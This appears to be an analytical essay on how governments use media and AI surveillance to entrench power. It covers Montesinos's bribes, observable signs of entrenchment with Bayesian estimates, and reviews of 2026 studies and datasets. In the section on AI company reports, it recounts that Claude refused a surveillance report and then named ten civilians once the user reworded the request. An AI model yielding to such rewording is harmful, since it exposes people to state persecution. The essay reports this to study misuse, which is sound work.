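McMillan and Zoido argue that captured judges are worthless to a government that has lost the media. They argue that captured media are valuable even without captured judges, but more useful with them. When Baruch Ivcher, the owner of Channel 2, broadcast reports on torture and on Montesinos's income, the government took away Ivcher's citizenship. Foreigners could not own a channel, so a friendly judge gave control of Channel 2 to the minority shareholders.

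One cable channel, Channel N, never took a bribe. It had only tens of thousands of viewers, and Montesinos probably thought it harmless. In September 2000 an opposition politician obtained a tape of Montesinos paying a congressman to change sides, and Channel N showed it repeatedly. The bribed channels soon gave in and broadcast it too. Montesinos fled, and Fujimori resigned by fax from Japan.

The prices reflect what Montesinos believed kept Fujimori in power, and he may have been wrong. But the tape's effect suggests he was right about television. The case supports the claim that media and platform owners are among a government's most valuable helpers. It also suggests that having many independent outlets protects the public even if most are corrupt, because the government has to silence them all.

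That protection could be weaker if people got their news from chatbots. Users of an honest chatbot can learn about a scandal, but each learns in private and cannot tell who else has heard. A million separate answers may bring fewer people into the street than one broadcast. Evidence may also be less convincing now. The congressman on the tape claimed the money was a loan. Today he could claim AI had made the video, and some of his supporters would believe him.

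### How far the comparison holds

These cases are a biased sample, because the Stasi's files and Montesinos's tapes are available only because both regimes fell. Suppose 100 governments bought the same surveillance system, 80 survived, and historians could open only the archives of the 20 that fell. The historians would have excellent evidence about failure and almost none about success. If nobody had taken that tape out of Montesinos's office, writers might now cite Fujimori's third term as proof that bribing television stations works.

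Writers can also reach the conclusion they want by choosing when to end the history. Someone who follows the printing press to the present can conclude that censorship failed, but an Italian scholar in 1650 would have seen it working, and the Church did not abolish the Index until 1966. A fairer test would take every government that had adopted a technology by a certain date and follow each for the same number of years. The censorship studies come closest to this because they track both listed and unlisted authors, whether or not the ban succeeded.

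Many people still find the record encouraging. Transformer points out that hardly any group of workers has permanently blocked a new technology, because many more people gained from cheap books and cloth than lost their trade. But a technology can spread while power becomes more concentrated, as happened with radio in Germany in the 1930s. A better argument for optimism is that rulers have rarely been able to control every copy of a useful tool. Protestant cities kept their presses, Channel N kept broadcasting, and Kenyans built a chatbot to explain a tax bill that their government wanted to pass.

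The case that AI breaks the pattern is that it can do some of the judging that every earlier technology on this list left to people. A press could copy text and a file could store it, but it took many people to decide what to ban and whom to arrest. The Stasi employed about one officer for every 180 citizens, not counting informants. At the same rate, China would need nearly eight million. Montesinos had staff transcribing the news around the clock to check that the channels were keeping to their contracts. Software can now transcribe the news, compare it with the contracts and report breaches.

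Much of the hope people draw from history depends on operators who leaked information or held back from using force. Somebody took the tape from Montesinos's office, and commanders in Leipzig decided to let a march go ahead.

AI has not replaced many of these people yet, though. It still makes bad mistakes when it judges people. Delhi's system, for example, wrongly placed 25 prisoners at a protest, and governments still need humans to make arrests and face crowds. AI may also meet stronger resistance than older machines did. Transformer notes that it threatens lawyers, doctors and writers, who have much more political influence than the Luddites had. One reader replied that AI replaces human thinking, whereas the press and the loom left people's minds as useful as before. Both points are mainly about jobs, not about who holds power.

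Some of the older findings should hold however good AI becomes. Producers who fear a vague rule will avoid more than it forbids, and a new government will inherit the tools the old one built. Neither finding depends on how many people it takes to run a system. The findings about refusal do, so they deserve less trust as AI takes over more of the work. Stopping the march in Leipzig in 1989 would have taken thousands of armed people, and stopping a crowd that size would still take thousands today.

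## Signs that AI is being used to entrench an elite

Historians could study the Stasi and Montesinos through internal records, but anyone who suspects a government of entrenching itself today has to judge from outside. Insiders may have good reasons to hide what they know.

Inspecting a surveillance system's equipment reveals little about whether it will be used to entrench an elite. Moscow introduced a face recognition system called Sfera as a modern way to pay for metro rides. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports that by 2022 police had also used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Many people who had joined earlier protests said that police arrested them before large holidays, when no new protest had begun.

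Entrenchment depends on effects, so a system that makes a government harder to remove entrenches it even if everyone involved meant well. Officials' motives are hidden and often mixed. A minister may want to catch thieves and also to know who organises marches. Motives matter more for predicting what officials will do with the next system.

When surveillance deters people from protesting, there are also no protests to count. Someone who already distrusts the government can therefore treat any outcome as confirmation, taking protests as the reason rulers want surveillance and the absence of protests as a sign that it works. The only way to guard against this is to decide beforehand which observations would count against the suspicion.

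### What to look for

| Mechanism | Observable sign | Innocent explanation | Fact that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Police buy face recognition after unrest, but not after rises in crime | Riots injure people, and police want to be ready for the next one | Whether police mostly search for violent people or for organisers |
| Watchlists | Police list people who attended a protest | Some of them attacked officers or shops | Whether each entry names an act, and whether the list includes government supporters who did the same |
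| Shared data | Police gain access to transport or welfare records | Detectives need them to solve murders | Which offences the resulting arrests are for |
| Contracts | A government makes a supplier remove limits on how it may use a model | Vague limits could block a lawful operation | Whether officials accept similar limits in a law, with inspectors to check |
| Force | Fewer people have to authorise force | Missile defences have only seconds to react | Whether commanders may use the system at home |
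| Chatbots | A company changes a chatbot's instructions without announcing it | Engineers often fix faults quietly | Whether only the answers about the owner or the government change |
| Refusals | A model refuses requests that could hurt one party | Users send more abusive requests about that party | Whether the difference remains when testers change only the party's name |

The first sign has the best evidence, since Chinese police bought more face recognition after unrest. But the study that found this did not show that the police ignored crime, and a riot is often both unrest and crime.

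Most of the facts in the last column are in search logs, arrest files and contracts, which the people under suspicion control. A refusal to release them is weak evidence of entrenchment, because honest police forces also keep secrets. But withholding a monthly count of searches by type of offence is harder to justify, because the count would not help criminals.

Sometimes it is easier to find out whether the innocent explanation is true. The Mexican state of San Luis Potosí made it a crime to use AI to imitate someone without permission or to deliberately spread AI-generated disinformation. In May 2026 the authorities used the law to detain two online journalists, who had apparently reported on a video in which a gang accused the governor of corruption (Vesteinsson, 2026, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*). The governor said the video was made with AI. Independent experts could check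 this, and if the video was genuine, the authorities could not justify the detentions as action against AI disinformation. Even if it was fake, they would still have to explain the detentions, because the law has an exception for journalism.

The Turkish parliament passed a bill in April 2026 to keep children under 15 off social media. Platforms would have to check ages through a government identity portal, which would link every account to a real name. Turkey often jails people for what they post, and if the government used a language model to search posts, real names would make it much easier to act on the results. But protecting children is a legitimate aim, and other governments have passed similar bans. If Turkey rejected an age check that hid users' identities from the state, that would suggest another motive, though not conclusively, because Vesteinsson finds that all current methods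 of checking age carry privacy risks.

Counting the people who authorise force can be misleading too. The Israeli army has used software called Lavender to suggest people in Gaza as targets. The army says that analysts check each one against international law and its own rules. Investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues found that analysts spent only 20 seconds confirming that a target was male. At that speed, an analyst could approve 180 targets an hour, and about 18 of them would be mistakes at the reported error rate of 10%. The army has used Lavender in a war, so this is not evidence that anyone is entrenching themselves at home. But it does mean that outsiders can learn little from a rule requiring human approval unless they also know how long each approval takes and how often analysts refuse.

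### How much one sign should change an estimate

Suppose 100 governments face unrest and 20 of them are using AI to entrench themselves. A certain sign appears in 60% of those 20 and in 20% of the other 80, so 12 entrenching governments show it and so do 16 others. For an observer who knows only that a government shows the sign, the probability that it is using AI to entrench itself is 12 in 28, or 43%. That is more than double the starting estimate of 20%, but an innocent explanation is still more likely.

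A second sign with the same rates raises the probability to 69% if it is independent of the first, meaning that within each group, governments with the first sign are no more likely than the rest to have the second. The second sign then appears in 7.2 of the 12 entrenching governments and 3.2 of the 16 others. Each sign triples the odds of entrenchment (60% divided by 20%), from 1:4 to 3:4 and then to 9:4.

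In practice, these signs often appear together. A supplier might sell cameras, watchlist software and links to other databases as one package, so a city that buys any of them gets them all. A second sign then adds much less evidence of entrenchment than it would if the city had bought each item separately.

| Entrenching governments with the first sign that also show the second | Other governments with the first sign that also show the second | Probability of entrenchment after both signs |
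|---|---|---|
| 60% (independent) | 20% (independent) | 69% |
| 75% | 50% | 53% |
| 90% | 80% | 46% |
| 100% | 100% | 43% |

Reports can depend on each other in the same way. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) summarises a report by Anthropic on the misuse of its models and a commentary by researchers at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates digital spying. Every case in the commentary comes from Anthropic's report, so a case that appears in all three documents is still only one piece of evidence.

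The starting estimate also matters. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classifies 44 countries, nearly a quarter of the world's total, as becoming more autocratic. That makes 20% a plausible starting estimate for entrenchment of some kind, but probably too high for entrenchment that relies on AI. For a government with strong courts and a free press, 5% might be more reasonable. One sign would raise that to 14%, and two independent signs would raise it to 32%.

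Nobody has measured rates like the 60% and 20% for any real sign. Researchers would have to look for the same sign in governments that later proved to be entrenching themselves and in governments that did not. For one popular sign, owning AI surveillance technology, the ratio of the two rates is probably close to one, which would make the sign useless. *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein 2022) found that 52 of the 97 countries known to have AI surveillance were democracies, so owning the technology is very weak evidence of what a government is doing with it.

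### Six systems in six countries

*From Democracies to Autocracies*, published in June 2026, is one of the few studies to compare how different kinds of regime build and use such systems. Sania and colleagues looked for systems that clearly used AI, came from a range of political regimes and had enough public documentation in English. They chose six:

- Flock Safety's number-plate cameras in the United States
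- British police vans with live face recognition
- SlimmeCheck, which Amsterdam built to detect welfare fraud
- Lavender in Gaza
- the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which police in the Chinese region of Xinjiang use to monitor residents, especially Uyghurs
- Sfera in Moscow

The researchers followed each system through ten stages, from the idea through procurement, testing and rollout to its current state. Their sources included investigative journalism, technical audits, procurement notices and leaked screenshots, most of which they examined in July and August 2025. At each stage they looked for features that could support six authoritarian practices, including weakening oversight, arresting people preemptively and excluding minorities.

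The researchers expected the features to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear division. Several systems drew on data people had provided for other reasons. Sfera can use passport databases, and IJOP includes records of second-hand car sales. Legal gaps were also common. Russia's law on biometric data exempts the police and security services, while Britain has a patchwork of recommendations instead of a specific law on face recognition.

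Some safeguards had little effect in practice. Police who search Flock's data have to give a reason, but many give reasons too vague for an auditor to tell whether the search was proper. Much of the harm did not require advanced AI. Xinjiang's cameras use sophisticated image recognition, but investigators found that people were chosen for detention using simple rules.

In *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, Bernard (2026) sees more of a pattern than the study reports. The Chinese and Russian systems involved control of information and preemptive arrests, while the American and Israeli systems had safeguards that existed mainly on paper. With six cases, the pattern could easily be chance.

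The study's main weakness as a guide to signs is that Sania and colleagues looked only for features that enable authoritarian practices and left features that work against them for later research. Almost any large police database would have some enabling features, so finding them in all six systems does not show how dangerous each one is. Requiring public documentation also favours systems that have already caused a scandal, because journalists rarely investigate a system that works properly.

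The method can also put very different cases in the same category. Suppliers built algorithms for Xinjiang's cameras that were meant to recognise Uyghurs. In testing, Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck wrongly flagged applications from people without Dutch citizenship more often than others. The study counts both as exclusion of minorities, but how officials responded once they learned of the problem is better evidence of their aims than the problem itself. Amsterdam tested for bias, found it and dropped the system, citing data that showed it did worse than the existing method.

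The study lists the United States and the Netherlands as liberal democracies, based on an earlier edition of the *Democracy Report*, but the 2026 edition no longer counts the United States as one. SlimmeCheck is therefore the only one of the six systems from a liberal democracy. It is also the only one that officials are confirmed to have shut down. This might mean that strong institutions are better at stopping bad systems, but a single case is very weak evidence for that.

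Sania and colleagues took their three types of system (surveillance, predictive policing and control of information) from *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025). None of the six systems they chose is mainly for controlling information, so the study doesn't cover chatbots or news feeds.

### Data on freedom and power

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) and Freedom House publish the best-known yearly measures of political freedom. V-Dem, a project based in Gothenburg, asks over 4,200 scholars and other experts to score countries on hundreds of questions. Freedom House, an American non-profit, rates internet freedom in its *Freedom on the Net* reports. These measures can show that a government is becoming harder to remove or criticise, but not how much AI contributed to the change.

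In V-Dem's digital survey, experts rate how comprehensively a government monitors political content on social media, from hardly at all to virtually everything. *Digital Society Survey Codebook* (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026) lists all the survey's questions, and none of their titles mentions AI. A government that replaced thousands of human censors with a language model might get the same score, even though it would need far fewer people to cooperate. The experts also have to estimate the extent of programmes that governments keep secret.

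Small changes in these scores can come from the experts themselves. V-Dem aims for at least five experts per question, and Mechkova and colleagues strongly advise against using a score based on three or fewer. The scores can also miss changes between elections. According to the V-Dem Institute, experts score election indicators only in years with national elections, so the American ones could not have changed in 2025. V-Dem also recalculates its whole dataset every year, so comparisons over time should use the newest version instead of old reports.

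Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025) assessed 72 countries, and conditions got worse in 27 of them. The 2026 edition assessed 38 and paused coverage of the other 34. Conditions got worse in 16 of the 38, a larger share, but the two shares are not comparable because Freedom House chose the 38 to represent a range of regions and regimes.

The 2026 edition's coverage also ends in May, just before Delhi's police began scanning student protesters. Its 21 questions concern the internet, so it could miss a camera at a metro station even in a country it covers. Its most dramatic findings this year are about governments shutting off internet access. Iran blocked most of its population from the internet for about 88 days, and Moscow lost mobile internet for 19 days in March. Shutdowns help a government control information but need little AI.

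### Data on the technology and its use

The Carnegie Endowment's *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022) has the opposite weakness, because it records surveillance technology but not what happened to people's freedom. It found public AI surveillance in at least 97 of 179 countries. Face recognition was the most common kind, used in 78 countries, and 38 countries monitored social media with AI. The index does not separate legitimate from illegitimate uses, and it excludes airport border controls and privately owned places such as shopping centres. It was last updated in March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so it does not cover what governments have since done with language models.

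A count of countries also doesn't measure how much each one uses the technology. *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, by IPVM, a publication that covers the video surveillance industry, argued that an earlier version misjudged how China compares with Western democracies, because China's use is far higher. It also found serious errors in the lists of supplier companies, and Feldstein corrected some entries in response.

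Procurement records are more detailed, with dates, buyers and sometimes prices, so economists could use them to link Chinese police purchases to unrest. But they don't show whom a government searched for. Intelligence agencies rarely publish their contracts, and a police force that downloads an open-weight model may not need a contract at all. The records can also omit private cameras. Sania and colleagues describe American businesses and homeowners' associations that buy Flock cameras and share the footage informally with police, who would not need a purchase order to get it.

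Reports from AI companies come closer to showing actual use, because a company can see what people ask its models to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes its cases as the most notable, not typical, so more cases in a later report would not show that surveillance had grown.

Surveillance can also continue after the account used to set it up is banned. *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the same report, describes a user who built a monitoring system with Claude that ran entirely on local models. Anthropic banned the account but could not switch the system off. In another case, Claude refused to produce a surveillance report, but gave guidance naming ten civilians after the user reworded the request.

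OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. They described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI found online activity that fitted some of the tactics, so this is better evidence than a sales pitch, though it relies heavily on what one user wrote.

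These reports tend to focus on certain kinds of actors. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes the company's mission as including the disruption of "authoritarian regimes and their proxies". An elected government that used a model against its critics might get less attention, especially if it was a customer. Anthropic could not see how the US Department of War used Claude, so it could not have reported misuse there. The Citizen Lab researchers also note that Anthropic's report reflects what one company could detect over a short period, and that the company is sometimes unsure who was behind an operation.

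Audits of AI models allow the cleanest comparisons because testers can change a single name in a request and keep everything else the same, as in the petition tests on Chinese and American models, which isn't possible with a police force. But an audit tests only the version available to the public on a particular day, and the company may change the system prompt the next morning. It also doesn't cover versions built for a ministry or measure how many people believe the answers.

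Researchers could combine these sources, for example by checking whether V-Dem's scores fell after countries bought the technology. They would then have to separate cause from effect, as Beraja and colleagues tried to do with Chinese cities. Evidence from one country that traces a purchase to a watchlist and then to arrests would be more convincing than a correlation across a hundred countries.

### Evidence against entrenchment

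The absence of a sign is evidence against entrenchment. In the example of 100 governments, 8 of the entrenching ones and 64 of the others do not show the first sign, so its absence lowers the probability of entrenchment from 20% to 11%. That holds only if somebody has looked properly for the sign. Where journalists cannot see contracts or talk safely to police officers, finding nothing is much weaker evidence.

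A written safeguard is weak evidence of innocence, because a government that wanted to entrench itself could write one and ignore it. A safeguard that has stopped leaders from doing something they wanted to do is stronger evidence. Suppose a court forbids the police to scan protests with AI, and the police switch the system off. If 10% of entrenching governments would obey such a ruling, compared with 40% of other governments, obedience would lower the probability that this government is entrenching itself from 43% back to 16%.

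Several other observations would count against the hypothesis:

- Police buy as much surveillance technology after a rise in burglaries as after a large protest.
- Searches lead to charges against the government's supporters as readily as against its opponents.
- Opposition legislators can inspect the search logs, and the police delete the data of people they have no reason to suspect.
- A chatbot treats requests about the ruling party and its rivals the same way.
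- Officials publish test results that embarrass them and abandon systems that fail, as Amsterdam did.

When a government loses an election and hands over power peacefully, that is strong evidence that entrenchment failed, but it does little to show that nobody attempted it. Orbán's defeat in Hungary, for example, did not show whether anyone in his government had hoped that AI videos would make the government impossible to remove.

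The signs can also conflict. Bangladesh had the largest improvement in internet freedom in both the 2025 and 2026 editions of *Freedom on the Net*, after the uprising that removed Sheikh Hasina. Vesteinsson reports that the country had its first year without an internet shutdown since 2016, and that the interim government reportedly banned shutdowns by law, although it has not published the final text. The same government barred Hasina's party from the February 2026 election. As of May, more than 280 journalists faced politicised charges, mostly over coverage that seemed too favourable to her party. Counting only shutdowns or only prosecutions would miss that the new incumbents gave up one means of control while using other old methods. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party, long in opposition, won the election and presumably now controls whatever surveillance equipment Hasina's government left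 behind.
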